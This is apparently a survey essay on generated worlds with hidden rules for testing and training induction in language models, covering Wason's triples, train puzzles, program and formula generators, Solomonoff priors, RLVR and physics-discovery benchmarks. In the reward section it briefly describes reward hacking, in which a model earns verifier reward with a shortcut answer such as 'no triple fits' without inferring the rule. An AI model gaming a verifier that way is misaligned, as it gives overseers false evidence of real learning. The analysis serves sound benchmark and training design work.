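# Procedurally generated worlds with known rules as training environments for induction

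## What a world with a known rule offers that real data do not

Induction is reasoning from particular observations to a general rule that also covers unseen cases. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give the problem a standard form for language models. An unknown function f turns each input x into an output y. The model sees some input-output pairs and has to state the f that best accounts for all the pairs, including those the experimenters withhold. In one task, f is an operation on lists of numbers. "Select the smallest item" fits the first two examples but not the last, while "select the first item" fits them all.

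Researchers who want to measure or train induction can make the data themselves. They write a program, the generator, that draws a rule from a large set and hides it from the solver. The rule may be a short program, an equation, a logical condition or a mechanism such as a faulty circuit. The generator then produces observations from the rule or answers the solver's experiments according to it. A hidden rule and the observations or experiments available to the solver make up one world, or instance, and all the worlds one generator can produce form a family. Another program, the verifier, scores the solver's answer. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) describes a suite of 27 such families, from the counterfeit-coin puzzle to simulated chemistry, whose verifiers check each answer against the hidden truth and return 1 or 0.

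A verifier with access to the hidden rule can score both predictive fit, which is how well a solver's answers match observations it has not seen, and rule recovery, which is whether the solver states a rule equivalent to the hidden one over the whole stated domain. Qiu and colleagues found that a model can succeed at either one while failing at the other. They tested the language model GPT-4 on MiniSCAN, a small artificial language in which commands translate into sequences of symbols. When GPT-4 predicted outputs directly, it answered 61.7% of the unseen items correctly but got no task entirely correct. The researchers infer that some of its correct answers came from something other than the rule. When GPT-4 instead wrote out rules and a conventional parser applied them, up to 95% of tasks came out entirely correct. But when GPT-4 had to apply its own written rules, the share of fully correct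 tasks fell from above 80% to almost zero.

### Why real data have no answer key

Suppose a chemist has forty measurements of a reaction's speed at different temperatures and a formula that passes close to all of them. She can fit the formula to thirty points and test how well it predicts the other ten. But she can't compare it with the law itself, because nobody knows the law. Infinitely many other curves pass just as close to the forty points but give different speeds at temperatures she never tried.

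Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009) gives an example in which someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The evidence excludes six oranges, but it leaves open one orange with eight apples, two oranges with six apples, and so on. A draft of the same entry, *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, calls it "contrastive underdetermination" when rival theories draw equal, or reasonably equal, support from the same evidence. The encyclopedia's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes this from holist underdetermination, which arises because scientists cannot test a hypothesis in isolation. If a chemist's prediction fails, the formula or the thermometer may be wrong, or the sample may be impure.

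Philosophers disagree about how far the problem reaches. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, rejects the thesis that all evidence necessarily underdetermines every theory, and blames it on "an impoverished account of induction". The case for generated worlds needs only the weaker claim that a given finite record is often consistent with several rules, in which case we cannot choose among them by their fit to the record.

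In a generated world, a learner's hypothesis can be checked against the known rule. The observations are still finite, so they can fit more than one rule, as real data can. With real data, a failed prediction may also be due to a faulty background assumption rather than the hypothesis being tested, which is the holist problem. A generated world without noise can remove this problem, because a reply of "does not fit" can only come from the rule.

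Real data are also hard to use as test material. If scientists already know the law behind the data, a language model may have read it, so a correct answer may be recall. Nobody can mark the answer if the law is unknown. A generator avoids both problems by drawing rules that no textbook contains, and Lorup's generators are built to exclude even the textbook examples of rule induction.

### Wason's triples, Eleusis and the trains

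Psychologists and game designers built worlds of this kind by hand, with a person as the verifier. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down triples of their own, with a reason for each, and after every triple he said whether it fit. He told them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude".

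Six students announced the correct rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong one, most often "increasing intervals of two", and one never announced a rule. Wason had designed the task so that the obvious guesses were all special cases of the true rule. Every triple that fit such a guess therefore also fit the rule, and the student heard yes each time. One student who guessed wrong tried 1 3 5, then 16 18 20, then 99 101 103, and concluded that the numbers could "hardly have any other connection" than adding two. She then announced two more wrong rules and gave up after 45 minutes. The students who were right the first time had tried eight triples on average before announcing a rule, compared with fewer than four for those who were wrong. They also tried 1.79 triples that conflicted with their stated reasons for each one that agreed, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong.

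Three students announced the same rule twice in different words, apparently believing they had changed it. A verifier of stated rules must recognise such rewordings as the same rule.

Wason also saw that his experiment was artificial because he could tell subjects whether their inferences were correct. "In real life", he wrote, "there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences."

Robert Abbott faced the same issue in designing Eleusis, a card game he invented in 1956. The dealer makes up a secret rule about which cards may join a line on the table, and the players learn about the rule by seeing whether their cards are accepted. Martin Gardner presented the game in *Scientific American* in 1959 as an analogy to scientific method. Abbott recalls in *Eleusis and Eleusis Express* that people kept suggesting that players should be allowed to state the rule and hear whether they were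 right. He always refused, reasoning that when a scientist publishes a theory, God does not declare whether it is right. In the 1970s he added the Prophet, a player who thinks he knows the rule and takes over the dealer's calls, which tests predictive fit. In 2006 the mathematician John Golden made a short version for schools, which Abbott came to accept. It tests rule recovery, because the player states the rule and the dealer confirms or denies it. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) has since applied the full analogy to language models, testing 12 of them on a benchmark in which the secret rule stands for a law of nature and each card for an experiment.

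*Inductive Inference of VL Decision Rules* (Michalski and Larson, 1977) presented a machine learning puzzle with ten drawings of trains, five heading east and five west. The task was to find what distinguishes the two groups. The computer scientist Donald Michie later printed the puzzle in the computer press, and readers sent him various theories that all fitted the ten trains. One theory was that eastbound trains have a short closed car, and another was that they carry more than two kinds of load. One reader added up the sides of all the shapes a train carried and classified it as westbound if the total divided 60 exactly. In 1994, *East-West Challenge* (Michie, Muggleton and colleagues) turned the puzzle into a competition with ten more trains, which a program had generated and Michie had sorted by a rule known only to him. All the earlier theories failed on the enlarged set. Competitors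 also received code for generating trains and testing concepts on them, so the competition already had most of the parts of a modern generated world.

### A rule over 1,000 triples

A small version of Wason's task shows how far fit and recovery can diverge. Let the domain be all ordered triples of the digits 0 to 9, repeats allowed, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The hidden rule is "strictly increasing". Any three different digits can stand in increasing order in exactly one way, so the number of triples that satisfy the rule is the number of ways to choose three digits from ten:

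$$\binom{10}{3} = \frac{10 \times 9 \times 8}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 120.$$

The solver learns that (2, 4, 6) fits and guesses that each number is two more than the last. Six triples satisfy this guess, from (0, 2, 4) to (5, 7, 9). All six are increasing, so the guess never accepts a triple that the rule rejects. It wrongly rejects the other 114 increasing triples, such as (1, 2, 3), and agrees with the rule on the remaining 886 triples, or 88.6% of the domain.

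That is further from success than it looks, because the statement "no triple fits" agrees with the rule on 88.0% of the domain even though it contradicts the solver's only observation. The agreement is this high only because 880 of the 1,000 triples are not increasing.

The same wrong guess gets a different score when the test cases are chosen differently. If a test draws half its cases from the 120 triples that fit the rule and half from the 880 that don't, the guess is right on all the non-fitting triples but on only 6 of the 120 fitting ones, or 5%. Its expected score is therefore (100 + 5) / 2 = 52.5%, barely better than chance. If the test uses only the six triples that fit the guess, as Wason's students did when they tried one series of twos after another, the score is 100%.

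Other guesses make the dependence plainer still:

| Guess | Triples it accepts | Agreement on all 1,000 | Expected score on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly increasing (the hidden rule) | 120 | 100% | 100% |
| Never decreasing | 220 | 90.0% | 94.3% |
| Increasing in equal steps | 20 | 90.0% | 58.3% |
| Each number two more than the last | 6 | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| No triple fits | 0 | 88.0% | 50.0% |

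The guesses "never decreasing" and "increasing in equal steps" each make exactly 100 errors on the domain, but their scores on a balanced test differ by 36 points. A fit score therefore depends on the choice of test cases as well as the guess. Rule recovery doesn't depend on that choice, because a stated rule either matches the hidden one on every triple or does not.

The two guesses also take different tests to refute. The solver can refute "never decreasing" with a triple that the guess accepts but the rule rejects, such as (2, 2, 6), and "increasing in equal steps" with one that the guess rejects but the rule accepts, such as (1, 2, 9). In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) take this analysis from the psychologists Klayman and Ha, who showed in 1987 that testing cases one expects to fit is a mistake only when the guess is too narrow. Random testing is slow for both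 kinds of guess. A random triple refutes the "two more" guess with probability 11.4%, so ten random triples all fail to refute it about 30% of the time.

Language models behave much as the students did. Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with categories of things, partly because models have very likely read about 2-4-6. When the hidden rule was "animal", for example, they gave the model three vertebrates. The best of 12 models found the rule in 75% of games, and models that mostly tested examples that fit their own guess did worse. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, used number triples and found the same correlation across eleven models. Test choice can't be the whole explanation, though, because when Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering, its success rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests fell from 0.50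 to 0.14.

For the digit triples, the number of rules that fit the examples can also be counted exactly. Each of the 1,000 triples either fits a rule or does not, so there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible rules, and 2<sup>980</sup> of them, about 10<sup>295</sup>, are consistent with twenty labelled triples. A solver has a chance of finding the hidden rule only because the generator draws from a far smaller set. Whether the rule is identifiable, meaning that the permitted observations can single it out from that set, depends on the generator's design. Once the solver has stated a rule, it is easy to check, because Lorup's verifier for rules over number triples compares it with the hidden rule on all 1,000 triples of its domain.

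### From an answer key to a reward

A check that a program can run by itself can be repeated millions of times, which makes it usable for training. *Tülu 3*, a 2024 report on training open language models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In its version, the model receives a fixed reward if its answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the training cycle for synthetic tasks. The training program draws a question, the model produces several candidate answers, and the verifier returns 1 or 0 for each. An update to the model's parameters then makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle repeats with another question.

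RLVR was first developed on problems where correctness has an objective definition, and *CurES* (2025) lists mathematics, code and logical deduction as the natural ones. Induction from real data isn't on the list, for the reasons given above. A generator makes induction suitable for RLVR by defining the correct answer.

*CurES* also credits the plain right-or-wrong reward with partly preventing reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way the designers did not intend. For induction, this depends on what the verifier counts as right. A verifier that rewarded 85% agreement on the digit triples would reward "no triple fits", and a model in training could learn to give that answer whenever fitting cases are rare. That answer is a shortcut, a way of earning the reward without inferring the rule. Rewarding only rule recovery prevents this shortcut, provided the verifier can recognise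 the rule in the model's answer.

The value of generated worlds for training therefore depends on two open questions. The first is whether a program can reliably check that a model has recovered the rule when the domain is too large to list and the same rule can be worded in many ways. The second is whether a model that has learned to recover rules generated by a program gets better at finding the rules behind real measurements, where nobody can confirm that its answer is right.

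## Generating tasks from random programs, formulas and logical rules

In the simplest generated tasks, the solver receives a fixed set of observations and runs no experiments. Generators for these tasks work in roughly the same way whether their rules are programs, formulas or logical conditions. They need a language for writing rules, a way to sample them, inputs to run them on, and filters to remove the many sampled rules that are useless.

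### One rule over lists, from draw to finished task

Take a language with six operations on a list of whole numbers: sort it, reverse it, drop its first item, double every number, keep only the even numbers, and keep only the odd numbers. Let a rule be two operations in a row, so that there are 6 × 6 = 36 programs. The generator picks two operations at random and gets "keep the even numbers, then drop the first item". It then draws some lists of digits and runs the rule on them:

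| Input | After keeping the even numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| [7, 4, 1, 8, 6] | [4, 8, 6] | [8, 6] |
| [2, 5, 8] | [2, 8] | [8] |
| [3, 9, 5] | [] | [] |
| [1, 2, 0, 9, 4] | [2, 0, 4] | [0, 4] |

The solver sees the inputs and outputs without the middle column and has to state the rule. If the generator draws lists of three random digits, about half of them will contain at most one even number and give an empty output. With five digits, only about 19% will, so longer lists give the solver more evidence about the rule.

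Many of the other 35 programs are useless as hidden rules. "Double, then keep the odd numbers" always returns an empty list, because doubled numbers are even. "Reverse, then reverse" returns its input, and "reverse, then sort" gives the same result as "sort". "Sort, then keep the even numbers" is the same function as "keep the even numbers, then sort". The generator can catch all of these by running every program on a shared set of test lists. It discards a program that gives the same output for every list, returns every list unchanged, or always matches the output of a rule it already has, including any single operation.

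The 36 programs express only 26 different functions. Three programs always return an empty list, one returns its input, and five are equivalent to a single operation. The remaining 27 express 20 different rules that need both steps. Comparing programs by their outputs can miss differences if the test lists don't reveal them. For example, "keep the even numbers, then drop the first item" and "drop the first item, then keep the even numbers" agree on every list that starts with an even number, so a generator that tested only such lists would wrongly count them as one rule.

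The designer still has to set the difficulty. Adding operations makes a rule harder to find, but it also makes a random program more likely to be worthless because it always returns an empty list. Once an operation removes every number, later operations can't restore any. The share of such programs is 8% with two operations, 19% with three and 31% with four.

### Rules taken from human code

Research on inferring programs from examples was long limited to small languages like this one. To get rules closer to real software, *Case2Code* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) took about 2.3 million Python functions from The Stack, a large collection of public source code. It used only functions that take an argument, return a value, and need no outside packages, files or network. A small language model, InternLM2-7B, read each function and wrote example inputs for it, and a Python interpreter computed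 the outputs. In one example, the solver has to work out what a function does from func(1) = 6, func(2) = 7, func(3) = 8 and func(4) = 9.

The filters resemble those for the list rules. Shao and colleagues dropped functions that gave the same output for every input, including those that always raised an error, and functions with very long outputs. They kept individual inputs that caused an error, since a failed call is also evidence about the function. About 1.3 million functions remained. The outputs come from running the code, so the language model can't make them wrong, though a badly chosen input can waste an example.

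GPT-4 solved 43.6% of 500 held-out tasks, compared with 90.2% on HumanEval, a standard test of writing code from a description. After training on the generated tasks, InternLM2-7B solved 44.5%, up from 25.6% when it had only four worked examples in its prompt. Its HumanEval score rose from 39.0% to 43.3%, but its score on MBPP, a similar test, fell from 56.8% to 54.5%. When the researchers mixed the tasks into general instruction training, the scores were 64.6% on HumanEval and 63.4% on MBPP, compared with 49.4% and 58.0% for the same training without them.

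Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, had a harder problem with inputs because they worked on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured input and output grids and must produce the output for a new input. A rule about finding the way through a maze needs an input with a maze in it, which random pixels won't provide. So the researchers wrote 100 "seed" programs by hand, each with an English description, a function that turns an input grid into the output grid, and another function that generates suitable inputs at random.

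A language model then read several seed descriptions and wrote a new one that recombined or altered their ideas. The pipeline looked up the seeds whose descriptions were most similar to the new one, and the model used them as examples for writing the new code. Running that code produced the grids. The researchers used this method to expand 100 to 160 seeds into as many as 400,000 problems.

Li and colleagues used the same problems to train two kinds of model from the same starting point. One learned to write the program behind the examples, and the other learned to produce the output grid directly. The two had similar overall success, but each failed on most of the puzzles that the other solved. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the training from different random starting points. Writing programs worked better for exact computation and for combining several ideas,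 while direct prediction worked better for looser visual concepts. Training on the same generated problems can therefore produce different skills, depending on whether the training target is the rule or the prediction.

Generating more problems from the same seeds kept improving both models, but adding more seeds soon stopped helping. Li and colleagues conjecture that each seed contributes a few core concepts and that a modest number of seeds covers nearly all the important ones.

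### Growing a formula as a tree

A generator can sample a formula by building a tree with an operator at each branching point and x or a constant at each leaf. The tree for x·x + 3·x has seven nodes, with a plus sign at the root and a multiplication sign on each of the two branches below it. At x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 the formula gives 0, 4, 10 and 18, and the solver gets these input-output pairs as data. The five-node tree for x·(x + 3) gives the same values for every x, so the filter has to treat the two trees as one rule.

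Suppose the generator places an operator with two branches at each node with probability 0.4, and otherwise ends the branch with x or a constant, each equally likely. The average tree then has five nodes, which sounds reasonable. But 60% of the trees consist of a single symbol. The probability q that a formula contains no x at all satisfies

$$q = 0.3 + 0.4\,q^2, \qquad q \approx 0.35.$$

Thirty-five percent of the formulas are constants and 30% are just x. Only the remaining 35% could make interesting tasks, and some of those, such as x − x, are also constant.

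One could instead list every tree up to some size and draw from the list uniformly. With three operators (plus, minus and times) and ten symbols for the tips (x and the digits 1 to 9), there are 10 formulas with no operator, 300 with one, 18,000 with two and 1,350,000 with three. If three is the limit, almost 99% of draws have three operators. About two thirds of those contain no x, because x is only one of ten symbols, so they are constants. Uniform sampling can therefore give mostly tiny formulas or mostly large ones, depending on what the designer makes uniform, and either way it produces too many constants.

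Fixing the size before drawing a tree removes the imbalance in length, and the size can also set the difficulty. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) do this in *RLVE* for an integration task. The generator draws a function and differentiates it, and the model has to recover the function from its derivative. They argue that a model that can integrate every function with N + 1 nodes can also integrate those with N.

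### Logical rules about trains

Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, turned Michalski's puzzle of eastbound and westbound trains into a generator. Their rules are short programs in Prolog, a programming language for logic. One of the simplest reads:

`eastbound(Train) :- has_car(Train, Car), car_len(Car, long).`

In words, a train is eastbound if it has a long car. The designer supplies a vocabulary of such conditions and a grammar that excludes meaningless combinations. The conditions cover properties like colour, length, walls, roofs and loads. The designer also sets the number of conditions in the rule and the number of trains in each class.

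The generator first draws a rule. It then draws random trains, uses the rule to determine each train's direction, and keeps those whose class isn't yet full, until both classes are full. A strict rule can require many draws. If one random train in twenty satisfies it, collecting 16 eastbound trains takes 320 draws on average. The generator then writes a prompt describing the trains and a validation program for scoring answers. The program accepts any rule that separates the listed trains correctly, even if it isn't the hidden rule, so a shortcut can also pass.

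At the first level the solver sees one eastbound and one westbound train with a single car each. The generator makes the westbound train by copying the eastbound one and changing only what the rule depends on. For the rule above, the two cars share their colour and wall type but one is long and the other short. The answer is almost on display. From level 6 onwards the generator draws all trains independently, and they differ in many irrelevant ways. Four of the 20 levels show how the other settings grow:

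| Level | Trains | Predicates | Conditions in the rule | Possible tasks (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10<sup>3</sup> |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 1–2 | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 12 | 16 | 9 | 3–4 | 10<sup>120</sup> |
| 20 | 32 | 12 | 5 | 10<sup>919</sup> |

The last column counts tasks, and nearly all of that variety must come from the trains, because five conditions drawn from twelve predicates give far fewer than 10<sup>919</sup> rules. A model trained on such a family may keep seeing new trains but only a limited range of rules.

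Helff and colleagues tested how some of these settings affect accuracy, averaged over several Llama models. Accuracy fell from 35.0% to 30.0% when the number of trains rose from four to six, from 30.0% to 20.5% when the trains were independent instead of copied, and from 7.2% to 2.6% when rules had two or three conditions instead of one or two. These comparisons are between neighbouring levels, which often differ in more than one respect. For instance, the levels with longer rules also have more trains, and the level where copying stops is also the first in which a language model writes some of the rules. The direction of each effect is plausible, but its size is hard to attribute to a single setting.

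### Libraries that mostly state the rule

Two large libraries extend this method to many kinds of problem. *RLVE*, by Zeng and colleagues, contains 400 hand-built environments, each with an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. For sorting, the template is an instruction to sort an array in ascending order, the generator draws the array, and the verifier compares the model's answer with the output of a sorting program. An integer d, starting from 0, sets the difficulty, which for sorting means the length of the array. During training, the system raises the highest d in use by one whenever the model solves at least 90% of the problems at that level.

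*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators with finer controls. Difficulty parameters set properties such as the number of nodes in a graph or the degree of a polynomial. Structural parameters change the kind of problem, for example through its number of dimensions or the depth of a proof. Stylistic parameters change only the wording, variable names or number formats.

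Most of these tasks aren't induction. Zeng and colleagues present six environments as representative of their sources, and all six state what a correct answer must satisfy:

| Task | What the solver receives | What it returns | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SLR*, trains | Labelled trains | The rule | Induction |
| *Case2Code* | Inputs and outputs | The function | Induction |
| *Reasoning Gym*, sequences and visual analogies | Examples of a pattern | The missing case | Induction, scored by prediction |
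| *Reasoning Gym*, spelling backwards | A word and the instruction | The reversed word | Computation |
| *RLVE*, sorting | An array and the instruction | The sorted array | Computation |
| *RLVE*, antiderivative | A derivative | A function that has it | Computation |
| *RLVE*, Sudoku | A partial grid and the rules | The full grid | Computation |

In the antiderivative and Sudoku tasks, the solver knows the exact condition its answer has to meet and can check the answer without help. Induction tasks don't give the solver that condition, though the two kinds of task may look alike because the generator starts from a solution and hides it. *Reasoning Gym* does include induction among its pattern-recognition tasks, but it also has much larger areas, such as algebra, geometry and graph problems, that require applying known methods. A gain from training on either library is therefore weak evidence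 about learning to find rules.

Many of the computation tasks would be easy to convert into induction tasks. If the sorting environment left out the word "sort" and showed three arrays with their sorted versions, the solver would have to infer the operation. The generator and the sorting program could stay as they are, but the verifier would need a way to score a stated rule.

### What the prior teaches

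A generator's prior determines how a well-trained solver guesses when several rules fit the evidence. Suppose a solver of the list tasks has seen only that [2, 5, 8] becomes [8]. Three of the 36 programs do this: "drop the first item" twice, "drop the first item, then keep the even numbers", and those two operations in reverse order. They give three different outputs for [7, 4, 1, 8, 6]. If the generator picks all six operations equally often, each of the three programs has a one in three chance of being the hidden rule, and the best possible solver has no reason to prefer any of them. If it picks "drop the first item" four times as often as any other operation, the chance that the rule drops two items rises to two thirds, and the best possible solver favors that rule.

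Neural networks can learn such odds from examples alone. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier result about networks trained to predict sequences from many randomly drawn sources. A network that fully minimises its prediction loss learns the prior probability of each source and predicts as a Bayesian reasoner would, weighting each source by its prior and by how well it fits the data so far.

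This raises the question of which prior to use if one wants a solver for every kind of rule. Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer in 1964. Feed a universal computer, one that can run any program, a stream of coin flips as its program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so a 10-bit program has a chance of 1 in 1,024 and a 20-bit program about 1 in a million. The probability of an output that starts with x is the sum over all the programs that produce one:

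$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here U is the universal computer, p a program, and x* any output that begins with x. Short programs dominate the sum, so the prior gives simple explanations more weight without excluding complicated ones. Solomonoff proved that predictions from M converge to the true probabilities for any computable source. Their expected squared error, summed over an infinite sequence, is at most K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source.

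No computer can calculate M exactly, because some programs run forever. Grau-Moya and colleagues approximate it by training networks on the outputs of random programs. They designed a language of seven instructions in which every string of instructions is a valid program, ran each random program for at most 1,000 steps, and kept up to 256 symbols of its output. They trained five types of network in three sizes to predict the next symbol. Each network was trained for 500,000 steps on 128 sequences per step, a total of 64 million sequences.

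Larger networks predicted better, and every type of network did worse on sequences from longer programs. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks on data from random Markov sources, for which an optimal Bayesian predictor exists, and the largest transformer matched it. Training on random programs helped less with other tasks, raising the transformers' accuracy slightly on 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers also failed when sequences grew from 256 to 1,024 symbols. The researchers never asked the networks to state the program, so the experiments measure how well they predict but don't test whether they can recover the rule.

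A simplicity-weighted prior still produces dull rules. An output that repeats one symbol forever has a very short program, so random coin flips produce it often. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that drawing instructions with unequal probabilities gave 137 times as many "interesting" programs. They also proved that a prior reshaped this way stays universal as long as it is computable and gives every finite program prefix a nonzero probability that shrinks to zero as the prefix grows.

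That proof concerns ideal predictors, and real training stops short of the ideal. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what the shortfall can cost. Let η be the number of bits by which a network's expected loss over a whole sequence exceeds the best possible, and let w be the prior probability of one particular source. The network's total squared error on that source is at most about

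$$1.1 \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w} \right).$$

When η = 0.001, the bound is about 12 for a source with a prior probability of 2<sup>−10</sup> and about 1,170 for one with a prior probability of 2<sup>−20</sup>. But when Li and Teng average over sources according to the prior, the extra error is only of the order of η. A test set drawn from the same generator as the training data would therefore not reveal the failures on rare rules.

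Li and Teng show that this worst-case bound is tight by constructing a predictor that goes wrong only after an opening that is rare under the prior. Their construction doesn't show whether trained networks fail in this way. Still, designers have a reason to generate extra worlds of any kind they care about. If every source is at most C times as common in use as in training, the average error is of the order of log C + Cη, and raising the training share of a neglected family lowers C.

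### Blind sampling or a language model

A language model can shift the prior towards rules that people find meaningful, but it takes more computation than a random number generator. In *Case2Code*, the model only had to write inputs, which took about 500 GPU hours, or 0.8 seconds of GPU time per function. Running and filtering the code then took an hour on 64 ordinary processors. Li and colleagues needed a model to write the rules as well, and they used GPT-4o-mini for most of their experiments to save money.

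When GPT-4 wrote the puzzle descriptions and GPT-4o-mini still wrote the code, the program-writing model's score on ARC rose from 11.1% to 18.8%, while the direct predictor gained less than two points. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to richer and more diverse problems.

Helff and colleagues more directly compare randomly sampled rules with rules from a language model. Among tasks in levels 6 to 10, Llama models solved 11.0% of those with randomly sampled rules and 2.5% of those with rules from a language model. But the random sampler only joins a few conditions together, while the language model was asked to use counting, negation, recursion and statements about every car. Part of the gap may come from these constructs, which could also be added to the random sampler's grammar. A long list of examples also doesn't guarantee variety. Of the 20 kinds of rule the prompt gives as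 patterns, two have different headings but are the same program for checking that all cars have different colours.

Rules written by people or language models also bring back the risk that a solver earns the reward by recall. Language models train on public code, so the hidden function in a *Case2Code* task may have been in the model's training data. Shao and colleagues removed overlap with the coding benchmarks, but that doesn't remove the functions from the model's earlier training data. Sampling rules blindly makes recall much less likely, at least once the rules are long enough that few people would have written them down.

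Familiar data is also useful. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that text written by people suits the tasks people want done, whereas running random programs on a universal computer may produce those tasks very rarely. For example, a random program could in principle play chess, but the chance of drawing one is negligible.

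## Simulated physics and hidden-rule games

The generators described so far give the solver a fixed set of observations. Scientists usually have to decide what to observe, and a model has to do the same if it learns about a world by running experiments instead of reading a list of examples. Simulated physics suits this well. The designer writes down a force law, a numerical method computes how objects move under it, and the model can set up any situation its budget allows.

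### From the first probe to the final law

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 worlds whose physics differs from ours. They designed every force law by hand rather than sampling the worlds from a prior. A program generates only the observations, simulating each experiment when the model requests it.

Their "oscillator" world contains a particle fixed at the origin and a movable probe. The strength of the force between them varies with time:

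$$G(t) = G_0 \cos(\omega t + \varphi),$$

so the attraction periodically turns into repulsion and back. The model knows none of this. Its prompt tells it that it is a physicist in a simulated universe whose laws may differ from ours, and explains how to format an experiment.

The model has up to 16 rounds. In each round it can submit a batch of experiments. For each experiment, it chooses the fixed particle's source strength, the probe's inertia, starting position and starting velocity, and the measurement times. The simulator returns the probe's position and velocity at those times, with random error added to the positions. The model can also write a candidate law as code with unknown constants and request a least-squares fit, which finds the constants that bring the law closest to the trajectories collected so far.

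Claude Opus 4.7 solved this world in one run and failed in another that differed only in the random seed. In the successful run, it released a spread of probes and noticed that their velocities oscillated. It then measured over much longer times, concluded that the force itself depended on time, and requested a fit to check this conclusion. The fit agreed with the data, and the model submitted its law in round 4.

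The failed run also began with a spread of probes, but at short times their motion looked like a plain attraction proportional to 1/r. The model then measured at even shorter times. A fit it requested in round 3 failed with an error, and in round 5 it submitted the 1/r law with eleven rounds unused. If the cycle starts at its peak, the force after a fiftieth of a period is still 99.2% (cos 7.2°) of its initial strength, so it looks almost constant in measurements that short. One measurement half a period later, when the force has reversed, would have been enough to rule out the 1/r law.

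At the end of a session, the model submits an explanation in words and a Python function with up to five unknown constants. The scoring program fits the constants to the model's own data and uses the function to predict new, noise-free trajectories. A separate language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation against a rubric written by experts. In a world with a screened force, which dies away exponentially with distance, an explanation gets full marks if it identifies the exponential suppression and gives a screening length between about 1 and 4 (the true value is 2). An explanation that gives a plain power law earns at most 6 out of 10. To pass a world, a model needs a squared prediction error below 10% of the variance of the test trajectories and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

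Wiemann and colleagues gave 11 models five attempts at each world:

| Model | Explanation score | Normalised error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
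| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The other four models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of gpt-oss, did not pass any world. Even the two leading models failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible masses or several unlabelled species of particle.

GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately than Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. With a budget of 2, 4 or 8 rounds, GPT-5.5 also gave better explanations. Its explanations and pass rate stopped improving after four rounds, though its prediction error kept falling. Opus 4.7 kept improving up to 16 rounds and overtook it. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as GPT-5.5 tending to settle on a law early and then tune its constants.

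They also placed the probes at random instead of letting the models choose where to put them. The two leading models did worse with random placements than with their own. The open-source models did about equally well with either, so their own placements seem to have been no more informative than random ones.

A law can also predict almost perfectly and still fail. In a world whose force comes from a "fractional" version of the usual field equation, Qwen3.5-397B submitted an inverse-square attraction with a mean squared error of 0.0005. The judge gave its explanation 5 out of 10 because it missed the fractional equation, though the score doesn't show whether the permitted experiments could have revealed that equation.

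### Changing a law the model already knows

A model that has read physics textbooks can name Newton's law of gravitation without running any experiments. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, therefore take textbook laws and alter them. They treat a law as a tree, like the formulas in the previous section, and change an operator or a number in it. Changing the exponent of distance in Newton's law could give

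$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2} \quad\longrightarrow\quad F = \frac{G'\,m_1 m_2}{r^3}.$$

The right-hand side must still have units of force, so the units of the constant change from N·m²/kg² to N·m³/kg². Every law in the benchmark contains a constant whose units can be adjusted in this way.

Reciting Newton's law now gives the wrong answer, as a simple experiment shows. The model keeps both masses fixed and measures the force at distances 1 and 2. Under Newton's law the force would fall by a factor of 4, but here it falls by a factor of 8, so the exponent is log₂ 8 = 3. The model has to vary the distance because at r = 1 the two laws differ only in an unknown constant.

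*Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) lists the 12 domains: gravity, electric forces, magnetic forces, heat conduction, refraction, radioactive decay, harmonic motion, polarised light, the speed of sound, elastic energy, the Bose–Einstein formula for how particles occupy energy levels, and heat transfer. An easy law has one or two changes from the textbook version, a medium law has one or two more than an easy one, and a hard law has one or two more than a medium one. Three domain experts among Zheng, Tam and colleagues curated the resulting 108 laws for plausibility.

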